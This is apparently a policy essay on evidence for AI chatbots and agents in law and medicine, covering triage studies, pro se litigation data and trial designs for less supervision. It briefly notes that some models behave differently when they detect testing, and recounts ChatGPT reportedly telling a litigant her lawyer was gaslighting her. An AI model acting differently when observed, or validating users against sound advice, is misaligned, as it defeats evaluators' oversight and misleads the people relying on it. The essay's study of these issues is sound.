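Suppose the plumber who is owed £3,000 could pay a lawyer £2,500 for an 80% chance of winning, or put in £1,800 worth of his own effort for a 50% chance. Hiring the lawyer would lose him £100 on average and doing it himself would lose him £300, so he gives up. If AI cuts the effort to £600, suing on his own would gain him £900 on average.

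With these numbers, AI makes self-representation the best choice for claims between £1,200 and about £6,300. Within that range, people with claims below £3,125 would otherwise have given up, so they gain access to the courts. Those with larger claims would have hired a lawyer, so they save money but accept a lower chance of winning.

The model assumes that people know their chances. If a chatbot tells the plumber his chance is 50% when it is really 10%, suing would lose him £300 on average. The access argument therefore depends on whether AI gives people a realistic view of their case, as well as on how well it drafts. The model also leaves out the debtor's costs and the court's.

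### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

The Oxford study that Wachter cited against Emanuel directly tests the access argument in medicine, because it compared people using chatbots with people using whatever they would normally use at home. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in the UK in 2024. Each participant received one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the rest mostly searched the web or relied on what they knew.

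The chatbots did far better alone than with a user.

| Stage | Cases in which a relevant condition was named |
|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Chatbot, during a conversation with a user | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| User, in their final answer | Under 34.5% |

Most of the loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users had no doctor to tell them which possibility mattered most, and they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions, since 39% of the conditions in their final answers were correct.

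In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

People without a chatbot were more likely than chatbot users to name a relevant condition, and about equally likely to choose the right course of action. On this evidence, the chatbots of 2024 failed to meet even the access argument's lower standard, since they did not improve on a web search. But the participants were acting out an illness, and better models have since replaced all three chatbots. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether users would benefit.

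Google's AMIE gives some reason for optimism about the first loss, because it questioned real patients and usually listed the right diagnosis. But those patients then saw a doctor, so the study does not show what they would have done with AMIE's list on their own. Simulated patients cannot settle this either. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

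### Advice on how urgently to seek care

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The first independent safety evaluation appeared a month later, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. For that evaluation, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave the system 60 scenarios written by clinicians, varied the details to produce 960 answers, and compared the answers with three doctors' advice.

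AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that one such tool advised too little urgency in 52% of emergencies and too much in 65% of non-urgent cases. It did well on cases of intermediate urgency and recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes. Its mistakes included telling patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to seek care within 24 to 48 hours.

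The advice also became less urgent when the scenario played the symptoms down. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7 for this effect, which would raise a 10% chance of less urgent advice to about 57%. This matters for people who use AI on their own, because patients often hope a symptom is nothing and describe it that way.

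These are serious failures, but the study had no group of people deciding without the chatbot, so its error rate alone can't show whether the chatbot leads more or fewer people to get care. In the Oxford study, people tended to underestimate the urgency of their condition whether or not they had a chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people with an emergency consult a chatbot, and without it 700 would have gone to hospital and 300 would have stayed at home. If the chatbot persuades half of the 300 to go but deters 10% of the 700, 80 more people get care. If it deters 25% of the 700 instead, 25 fewer do.

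### More people are suing without a lawyer

Courts record who has a lawyer, so legal researchers can look at what people have actually done with AI. Shah and Levy (2026) studied US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. For about two decades, people without lawyers accounted for around 11% of cases. By the 2025 fiscal year, their share was 16.8%, and the number of such cases had risen from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

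The growth was mostly in cases where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and there was almost none in patent and securities cases. That pattern is consistent with AI causing the growth, but Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study can't prove it, and Shah and Levy themselves don't claim to have identified a causal effect.

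Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that produces legal AI benchmarks, made a stronger comparison by using prisoners' petitions in the same districts as a control, since prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more among people outside prison than among prisoners, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. A local change that affected both groups could not explain this gap, but something other than chatbots that affected only people outside prison could.

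Estimates of how many complaints AI helped to write are less reliable. Shah and Levy's detector flagged 18% of a sample of complaints from early 2026, including some by lawyers. In Santa Clara County, California, researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints they examined from 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that the same team showed one detector could flag from 10% to 98% of a single set of complaints, depending on its settings.

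Most of the new litigants probably would not have sued without AI. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, filings by plaintiffs without lawyers rose by an average of 2,271 a quarter, while filings by lawyers fell by only 1,017. Some of that fall began before ChatGPT.

It is less clear whether the new litigants are the people the access argument is about. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who got the filing fee waived because they could not afford it fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Total filings grew so much that the number with waivers probably still rose by about 30%. Many plaintiffs without waivers may be able to afford the $405 fee but not a lawyer.

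Nearly all the growth also came from people bringing cases, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. We can learn little from this about the people most in need of help, such as tenants facing eviction and people sued over debts, because state and local courts handle over 90% of US civil litigation.

### What happened to their cases

Plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to research cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Shah and Levy found that the outcomes of such cases have changed little since AI became available. Among cases resolved within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards, and plaintiffs won fewer than 1% in both periods.

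But the number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. If some of these went to people with good claims who would otherwise have given up, AI has helped them even though the success rate is no higher. The records do not show how much defendants paid, or whether they settled weak claims because fighting them would have cost more.

Cohen-Sasson's results are less encouraging. He used writing style to identify complaints that AI had probably drafted, and compared them with other recent complaints by people without lawyers. The AI-style complaints cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Their cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered. He interprets this as AI giving people access to drafting but not to a remedy.

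This does not show that AI made anyone's case worse. The plaintiffs who used it were more often first-time filers and may have had weaker claims to begin with. Some would not have filed without AI, so their results should be compared with having no case. The method probably also misses people who got advice from AI but wrote the complaint themselves, and they may have been more careful users.

### The cost to courts and opponents

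A litigant who uses AI to file a hopeless claim burdens other people. By mid-2025, cases with a self-represented party generated 158% more docket entries (motions, responses, orders and other recorded events) per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Most of the increase came from there being more cases, but each case also produced 38% more entries. Lawyers' cases produced 23% more, so people without lawyers are only part of the reason case files are growing. Cases still took about as long as before.

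Some judges find AI-assisted filings easier to rule on, including Judge Braswell, who is quoted in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). But lawyers told Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, that companies that collect mortgage payments face suits full of invented citations and arguments that courts have already rejected.

Courts punish invented citations, but few penalties against people without lawyers are known. TechRound's *AI gave everyone a lawyer now the courts are drowning* counts at least 24 such people who have had to pay since mid-2023, including a plaintiff in Illinois whom a judge fined $1,500. A lawyer in Oregon had to pay $109,700, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*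 notes that nobody keeps a similar record of successes, so lists of sanctions give a one-sided picture.

### Nippon Life against OpenAI

The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI over an opposing litigant's use of ChatGPT. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer in January 2024. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) gives the insurer's account of what followed. A year after the settlement, her lawyer told her that the release she had signed prevented her from reopening the case. She gave the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her. ChatGPT replied that he had, and she dismissed her lawyers and used it to try to reopen the case.

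When the court refused, she used ChatGPT to bring a new lawsuit, according to the complaint described in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Nippon says the two cases produced more than 60 filings. It wants $10.3 million from OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, assisting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. Nippon's suit was still pending in October 2026.

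OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It says the chatbot "advances access to justice", and argues that software cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's other claims require. Kalish thinks OpenAI is trying to have it both ways. The two positions can be consistent, since a law book also improves access to justice without intending anything, but ChatGPT, unlike a law book, can read a client's letters and tell her that her lawyer is misleading her.

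The court may never decide whether a company can offer legal advice through a chatbot. Illinois has a 1917 law against corporations providing legal services, but Nippon relied on an older one aimed at unlicensed individuals. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that product liability, the law on defective products, is a better fit. A court could then decide whether OpenAI's design foreseeably led to meritless filings that harmed someone else, without deciding whether software can practise law.

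A Florida pastor has also sued OpenAI, saying ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

### Whether to restrict the advice

The case for restricting chatbots is that the people who most need advice are often the least able to judge it. Illinois's supreme court gave a similar reason in 1841, when it rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent and said the licensing law protected litigants from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". If Nippon's account is right, Dela Torre's case adds another reason, because the chatbot talked her out of sound advice from her own lawyer. The access argument does not apply to people who already have a lawyer, and some of them will always use a service that is open to everyone.

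The case against banning this use of AI is that people would lose its help without gaining a professional's, and would still have to answer the lawsuit or decide whether to go to hospital. Court records also give little support for a general ban on AI legal help, since the overall pattern of outcomes has hardly changed while many more people have been heard.

A legislature can also regulate only some advice. New York's legislators have considered a bill that would stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let people sue when they do, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. That would prevent one kind of deception, but a chatbot that says it is not a lawyer can still give bad advice. By contrast, the federal Healthy Technology Act would let AI qualify to prescribe drugs.

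The evidence supports a narrower rule more than a ban. The rule could require makers to show that their chatbots recognise emergencies even when users play them down, and that they warn users about deadlines and signed releases. This would address the worst known failures and still let the plumber get help writing his claim.

### A trial against no help

In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) call for large trials that follow patients' outcomes. They warn that researchers will depend on companies to share data, because much of patients' AI use happens outside clinics.

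For patients, a trial could recruit people without a regular doctor and randomly offer some of them a health chatbot, with instructions on how to use it. A second group would use whatever they normally use. When participants fell ill, researchers would record what they did and check their medical records a month later for serious illness, delayed treatment and unnecessary emergency visits. A third group with access to a nurse by telephone would show whether the money would be better spent on nurses than on chatbots.

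In law, a state court could run the trial with people sued over debts, many of whom never reply. The court would send everyone its usual leaflet and give a randomly chosen half free access to an AI service. Researchers would record who responded, what each person ended up owing, and how much work each case made for the court and the creditor. Lawyers who did not know which group a case came from would judge whether the result was right, since helping someone delay paying a valid debt is not a clear benefit.

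People in the comparison group can use free chatbots anyway, which makes the effect of offering AI harder to detect. Suppose 60% of people without AI fail to respond, and using AI cuts this to 50%. If everyone offered AI used it and nobody in the comparison group did, the trial would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the offer raised the share who used AI by only 30 percentage points, the difference between the groups would shrink to 3 points, and the trial would need about 4,200 people in each group for the same chance.

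## What evidence would justify less supervision in medicine

A health system that wants doctors to check fewer of an agent's decisions needs to know that patients do about as well as they would with a doctor and that serious harm is rare enough to accept. No single study can establish both, so developers usually begin with studies that put nobody at risk and work up to ones in which the agent's decisions take effect.

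### From old records to live patients

The cheapest test runs the agent on past records. For lisinopril renewals, researchers can collect thousands of old requests, make sure to include the rare dangerous ones, and see which the agent would have approved. But the agent can't ask the patient in an old file about missed doses, and the file shows only what happened after the doctor's decision. If the doctor renewed the drug and the agent would have refused, researchers can't know how the patient would have done without it.

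In **silent running**, or shadow deployment, the agent works on current patients' cases, but the people treating them don't see its answers. It receives requests as they arrive, including the messy ones that researchers tend to exclude, and it cannot have seen the outcomes in training. Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which is probably harder to do when the cases are live. Silent running can't show what patients would do with the agent's advice.

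In supervised use, the agent interacts with patients and a doctor approves each decision. Researchers learn whether patients understand the agent's questions and answer them fully. But the doctor's corrections hide the agent's mistakes, so the study has to record what the agent would have done without correction.

Only a randomised trial that measures patient outcomes can show whether people end up healthier or sicker when the agent decides. Even a large trial will miss very rare harms, which is the main reason to monitor the agent after release. Monitoring covers far more patients and can detect a decline in performance, but it usually has no comparison group. It can also miss harms when patients fall ill and go to a hospital that doesn't report them to the agent's maker.

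### How many clean cases are enough

If an agent has handled *n* patients and the true rate of serious harm is *p*, the chance that none of them came to serious harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When none did, statisticians usually set the upper limit on *p* at the value where this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

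| Cases with no serious harm | Highest rate still plausible | Serious harms per million cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

In Utah's Doctronic trial, doctors approve 250 prescription renewals and later review another 1,000 before they switch to checking samples. Even if they found no serious harm in those 1,250 cases, the true rate could still be about one in 400 renewals. It may be far lower, but 1,250 cases are too few to show that.

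The rule also assumes that future patients resemble past ones, that the software stays the same and that follow-up detects every harm. If follow-up detects only half of the harms, ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes 60,000 cases with no recorded harm instead of 30,000. If follow-up detects every harm and finds one, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the number of cases needed rises to about 47,000.

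### Choosing how much worse is acceptable

A non-inferiority trial tests whether an agent causes at most slightly more harm than a doctor. It allows for a small difference because every result has some uncertainty, so no trial can prove that the two are exactly as safe. Before the trial, researchers set a margin, which is the most extra harm they would accept. The agent passes if the whole plausible range for the extra harm is below that margin.

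If 2% of patients come to serious harm in the six months after a doctor's renewal, and the margin is half a percentage point, a trial with about 12,300 patients in each group would give an equally safe agent an 80% chance of passing. If that trial found 2.1% with the agent, the difference could plausibly be as high as 0.45 points, and the agent would pass. With 3,100 patients in each group, the same result would be compatible with 0.8 points of extra harm, and the agent would fail. The smaller trial would be enough if the margin were one point, so a company has a financial reason to ask for a wider margin.

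The margin must be smaller than the benefit of the care the agent replaces. If doctors' renewals prevent three serious harms per 100 patients, an agent could pass a trial with a three-point margin even if it were no better than no treatment. Trial designers often set the margin to preserve at least half of the benefit. Within that limit, the choice is a value judgement about how much extra risk is acceptable for what patients get in return. Someone with no doctor might accept half a percentage point of extra risk for a quick, cheap renewal, but someone with a good doctor would gain little from it.

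A trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues, described in the review *Artificial intelligence in obesity management*, shows why the margin matters. It assigned 368 adults with prediabetes to a year-long programme led by either an app or human coaches. In the app group, 31.7% met a combined target for blood sugar, weight and exercise, compared with 31.9% in the coached group. The app's result was within the margin, but it was also compatible with the app being 8.2 points worse, which would mean about a quarter fewer successes than with coaches. That shortfall may be acceptable for a programme that more people were willing to start (93.4%, compared with 82.7% for coaching), but it would be far too large for a system that diagnoses heart attacks.

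Margins can also add up across updates. If each new model only has to come within half a point of the previous one, four updates could add two points of harm. Every version should therefore have to pass the same comparison with doctors as the first.

### The eye test that needs no doctor

In 2018 the FDA authorised its first autonomous diagnostic AI, IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, which can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the pictures, and the software decides, without a doctor reading them, whether the patient should see an eye specialist.

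*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested a system that detects diabetic eye disease on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, but an independent reading centre supplied the diagnoses used to check its results, and the researchers froze the software before the trial began. They had discussed the targets with the FDA: 85% for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the system detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of other patients it clears). Among the 819 people with usable results, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The system missed 25 of the 198 people with disease, but detected all 16 who had the most advanced form. The plausible range for sensitivity started at 81.8%, so the true figure could still be below the target.

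An almost identical version had scored 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to a stricter reference standard, photographs taken by clinic staff with four hours of training, and a less selected group of patients. If an agent has been tested only on tidy old records, its score could fall as much in a real clinic.

A sensitivity of 87% was acceptable partly because the alternative was poor. In earlier studies, eye doctors examining patients found 33% to 73% of the cases that the same grading standard identifies, and fewer than half of people with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations. The software also looks for only one disease. It did not flag six people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the researchers estimate that about two of them had glaucoma.

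The system's later record on access is good. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, and the maker accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%. Rival systems have followed. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them, AEYE-DS, on more than 1,200 patients. None of these figures measures how much sight the software has saved. A specialist will discover a false alarm when examining the referred patient, but nobody routinely re-examines patients the software clears.

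### X-rays and mammograms

ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, is certified for autonomous use in Europe, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. *AI Enters the Radiology Department* describes how its original maker, Oxipit, planned to introduce it at each clinic. The company would run the clinic's past X-rays through the system, then evaluate it in use before letting it work alone.

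How much work the software saves depends on how many patients have normal X-rays. In a Danish study reported in AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, ChestLink could have handled 28% of the normal X-rays but only 7.8% of all X-rays, because most patients had abnormal ones. Software limited to high-confidence cases can be safe and still leave radiologists with most of their work.

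AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish trial of 31,301 women in which AI alone declared low-risk mammograms normal and radiologists read the rest with its help. This cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Two radiologists also read every mammogram in the usual way, so they could still catch a cancer in a woman whom the AI had wrongly cleared. But a cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed would stay hidden until it caused symptoms or appeared at a later screening.

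A Swedish trial assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without AI. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. A case for autonomy needs this kind of outcome data. However, one radiologist still read each low-risk mammogram in the AI group, according to RACGP's *AI-supported breast screening*. The result therefore supports replacing the second radiologist with AI, but it is little evidence for screening without any radiologist.

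### The insulin trial

The JAMA essay cites a small trial of voice-guided insulin, *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (2023). Nayak, Vakili and colleagues recruited 32 people with type 2 diabetes at Stanford clinics and randomly gave half of them a smart speaker that asked each day about their blood sugar and insulin, then told them what dose to take. The other patients' clinicians adjusted their insulin as usual.

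Patients using the assistant reached the right dose much sooner than those receiving usual care. After eight weeks, 81% of them had their blood sugar under control, compared with 25% of the usual-care group. Neither group had a severe episode of low or high blood sugar. But only 16 patients used the assistant, so the true rate of severe episodes among its users could have been as high as 17%.

The design is a good model for testing an agent, because the assistant changed doses without a doctor approving each change and the researchers measured what happened to patients. But the trial is weak evidence for today's agents, because the assistant followed fixed rules and a clinician had chosen the starting dose, the target and the instructions for adjusting the dose. Nayak and colleagues write that they did not design the technology to decide doses independently. The assistant's patients also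 had an average of 7.3 dose changes, compared with 1.6 in the other group, so much of the benefit may have come from daily contact. A third group, with a nurse applying the same rules by telephone, would have shown how much.

A similar app, UpDoc, has since reached the market. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that a language model talks to the patient while fixed rules calculate the insulin dose. The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025 without a clinical trial. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "not applicable" because the company only had to show that UpDoc was equivalent to an older product. The company supplied software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. The FDA also approved a list of future changes in advance, such as new languages, on condition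 that the dosing rules stay fixed. Approving updates in advance is reasonable when engineers can check every possible dose, but they couldn't do that if a language model chose the dose itself.

### Why a general agent is harder to test

LumineticsCore receives photographs of the retina and gives one of a few answers, whereas patients can tell a general agent anything, in any order, and the agent can reply in countless ways. Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal, who want regulators to treat clinical AI more like a clinician, argue that nobody could evaluate every possible interaction before approval (as reported in RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI*). Researchers can therefore test only a sample of conversations, which may not include any like the dangerous ones.

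Testing an agent on rare diseases requires very large studies. To rule out a miss rate above 5% for one condition, a study would have to include about 60 patients who have it, and the agent would have to recognise them all. If the condition affects one patient in 10,000, finding 60 would take about 600,000 ordinary patients. The retina trial faced a milder version of this problem and recruited extra people at higher risk. For a general agent, researchers would have to do the same for hundreds of conditions, mostly using old records or actors.

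An average can also hide harm to a small group. If 30,000 cases without serious harm include 600 patients who speak little English, the record rules out a rate of serious harm above one in 10,000 overall, but only above one in 200 for that group. The retina trial found no significant difference in sensitivity by sex, race or ethnicity, which is reassuring for software that reads photographs. But an agent that relies on conversation can treat patients unequally in more ways, because it also has to handle accents, dialects and poor literacy.

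The company that runs a medical agent often rents the underlying model from another company, which may replace it several times during a single trial. If the tested version stays in service, the evidence keeps its value but patients miss out on improvements. Repeating every study for every update would be too slow. The practical compromise is to rerun a large secret test after each change and require new clinical evidence if the agent's decisions shift noticeably.

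### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the evidence a company needs depends on whether its software counts as a medical device. Under the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from recognised medical information, support the professional's decision instead of directing it, and let the professional review the basis for its advice. The FDA also said it would not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

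Goodman and Morgan expect many tools that suggest diagnoses or take histories to reach clinics under an exemption from FDA review. The exemption relies on a doctor checking the tool's advice, but the trials of human review suggest doctors often do this badly. It does not cover agents that act alone or advise patients directly. Even so, the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, so in practice Utah has set the evidence required for the best-known prescribing agent.

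The FDA is considering a different approach in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper it published in August that sets no requirements. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the approach would rank each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. For example, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Companies would first test the complete product, including how it escalates emergencies, performs for different groups of patients and uses tools. They would then confirm the results with one or more of five methods, ranging from analysis of old records to prospective studies, which only some products would need.

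The paper also discusses whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this, arguing that early studies test only one version of a product and can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics is right about versions, and only monitoring can find the rarest harms, but the first patients would bear the extra risk. Accepting that risk is easier to defend for acne creams, where harm is mild and stops with the treatment, than for blood thinners, where the first sign of a problem may be a fatal bleed.

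The FDA received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*) and plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

Another part of the US government, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), is paying for the evidence through ADVOCATE, a programme to build the first FDA-authorised clinical agent. ARPA-H is spending up to $62.7 million on it over four years. Three companies, including UpDoc, are developing agents that support people with heart failure between visits and do some of the work autonomously. The companies must apply to the FDA within 24 months. Stanford is building a second AI system to monitor the agents, and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory is the outside evaluator. Kaiser Permanente plans both shadow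 deployments and randomised trials.

This is close to the full sequence of evidence, and the evaluator does not sell the product. But EverGlade's *ARPA-H Launches ADVOCATE to Transform Cardiovascular Care with Agentic AI* places the large studies of patient outcomes in a second phase, after the first 24 months, so the FDA may receive the applications before those results exist.

The European Union regulates medical software according to the harm a wrong decision could do. ChestLink is in class IIb, the second-highest class. An independent body must assess the evidence for devices in this class before they are sold, and the maker must monitor their safety afterwards. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, which include most medical AI that needs such an assessment, but it does not require a doctor to approve every output. Great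 Britain still accepts most devices certified under the EU system. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and officials work out how to test products that don't fit the existing rules well. Neither the EU nor Britain has set how many cases an agent must handle safely before it may prescribe alone.

### An evidence package for one task

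Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, asks for prospective studies that count prescribing errors, drug interactions, side effects and patients' outcomes, but gives no figures. For an agent that renews lisinopril for adults with stable blood pressure, a package might look like this:

| Stage | What researchers would do | Result needed to continue |
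|---|---|---|
| Past records | Run the agent on 5,000 old requests, plus 300 in which renewal would have been dangerous because of high potassium, failing kidneys, pregnancy or a new drug | It escalates all 300, which rules out a miss rate above about 1% |
| Silent running | Have the agent assess 3,000 new requests while doctors with the full record decide without seeing its answers | Independent doctors find no dangerous renewal, which rules out a rate above 0.1% |
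| Supervised use | Have doctors approve another 3,000 decisions, and give a random tenth of the patients a blood test within a week | No dangerous renewal, counting any that a doctor stopped |
| Randomised trial | Let the agent decide for 12,300 patients and doctors for another 12,300, then compare deaths, emergency admissions and dangerous potassium levels over six months | Less than half a percentage point of extra harm, and blood pressure control that is no worse |
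| Monitoring | Follow the first 30,000 renewals after release through hospital and laboratory records | No serious harm that a doctor with the full record would have prevented |

A hospital or university should choose the 300 dangerous cases and keep them secret so that the company can't train its agent on them. The early stages should also compare the agent's decisions with and without the full medical record, to test whether Utah was right to let Doctronic renew prescriptions without that record.

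The blood tests are meant to find problems that neither the agent nor the doctor thought to ask about. In the randomised trial, patients whom the agent escalates to a doctor must stay in the agent's group, because how well it refers patients is part of its performance. Goodman and Morgan attribute roughly 80% of adverse events to poor handovers and want researchers to study how AI should pass cases to doctors. In this trial, researchers could count how many escalated patients reached a doctor in time and check whether the agent's summary included the reason for concern.

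An agent that passed the first three stages could renew prescriptions for the patients in the trial, with doctors reviewing each renewal after it took effect. If the agent passed the trial, doctors could review only a sample of renewals while monitoring continued. If a patient suffered serious preventable harm, doctors would go back to approving each renewal before it took effect until investigators understood the cause. After each model update, the company would test the new version on the secret cases and put it through another period of silent running before letting it make any decisions.

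The programme would probably take two or three years, mostly because of the trial. A health system could shorten it by running the trial within its ordinary refill service, where staff already record prescriptions, blood tests and admissions. Trials of different companies' agents could also share one control group of patients treated by doctors, so each company wouldn't have to pay to recruit its own.

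## What evidence would justify less supervision in law

Law has few outcomes as clear as the deaths and blood tests that a trial of prescription renewals can compare. Suppose an agent settles a plumber's £3,000 claim for £2,200. That is a good result if the debtor was close to insolvency, but a poor one if the debtor would have paid in full a week later. Two experienced solicitors could disagree about which it was, and because most disputes settle in private, other solicitors can rarely judge the result at all. A stubborn opponent can also make good work look bad. No agency tests legal AI before companies sell it, so a firm that wants its lawyers to check less has to decide for itself what evidence would justify that.

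### Five ways to measure legal work

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert marking | Whether the work contains what an experienced lawyer would expect | Facts that never reached the file |
| Blind comparison with lawyers | Whether the agent does at least as well as the people it would replace | Faults that the agent and the lawyers share |
| Citation checks | Whether each authority exists and supports the point | Authorities the agent should have found |
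| Case outcomes | Whether clients won, and how much they received | Private settlements, and claims that nobody brought |
| Complaints | Failures that clients noticed | Failures that clients can't recognise, and harm to the other side |

The Legal Aid Agency, which pays for lawyers for people in England and Wales who cannot afford them, already routinely has experienced practitioners grade samples of firms' closed files on a five-point scale. In *Contesting Professionalism*, Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson (2003) used this kind of marking, among other measures, to compare solicitors with non-lawyer advisers. They found that specialising in an area of law predicted good work better than being a solicitor did. The same method could be used to compare an AI firm with an ordinary one.

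Disagreement among markers matters less in a blind comparison, where researchers give the same files to an agent and to two solicitors who work separately. If the solicitors agree on 80% of files and the agent agrees with each of them on 79%, the agent differs from solicitors about as often as they differ from each other. Someone would still have to read the files where the advice differs, because the agent's advice could be more dangerous than a solicitor's.

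Case outcomes can show how an agent compares with human help only if people are randomly assigned to one or the other. Otherwise, people with simple claims may choose the agent and make it look good. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) randomly selected which people appealing over unemployment benefits would be offered help from Harvard law students. The offer had no clear effect on who won, but it delayed the decisions. So the human help that an agent would replace needs testing too.

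Complaints are the easiest measure to collect and probably the worst. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026) says that some reports came from senior judges and others from solicitors reporting themselves. A judge can easily discover an invented case, but a client whose solicitor settled for too little may never find out. Nobody can turn the 42 reports into a rate without knowing how many matters involved AI.

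### Where courts accepted a machine's decisions

In one part of litigation, courts have for years let software make decisions that no lawyer checks individually. Each side in a lawsuit must usually give the other the relevant documents it holds, in a stage called disclosure in England and discovery in the United States. A company may have a million emails to go through. In technology-assisted review, a lawyer who knows the case marks a first batch of documents as relevant or irrelevant. The software learns which words and other features separate the two groups, then ranks the remaining documents by likely relevance. The lawyer marks another batch, the software revises its ranking, and this continues until new batches contain few relevant documents. Lawyers read the documents near the top of the ranking, but almost nobody reads the rest, so the software excludes those on its own.

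Lawyers were worse at finding relevant documents than they believed, which helped justify less supervision of software that did the same work. Blair and Maron showed in 1985 that a legal team had found about 20% of the relevant documents when it thought it had found 75%. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery* (2011), Grossman and Cormack reported that technology-assisted review found 77% of relevant documents on average, compared with 59% for human reviewers. They had picked teams that used the technology unusually well, so the gap in an ordinary firm may have been smaller.

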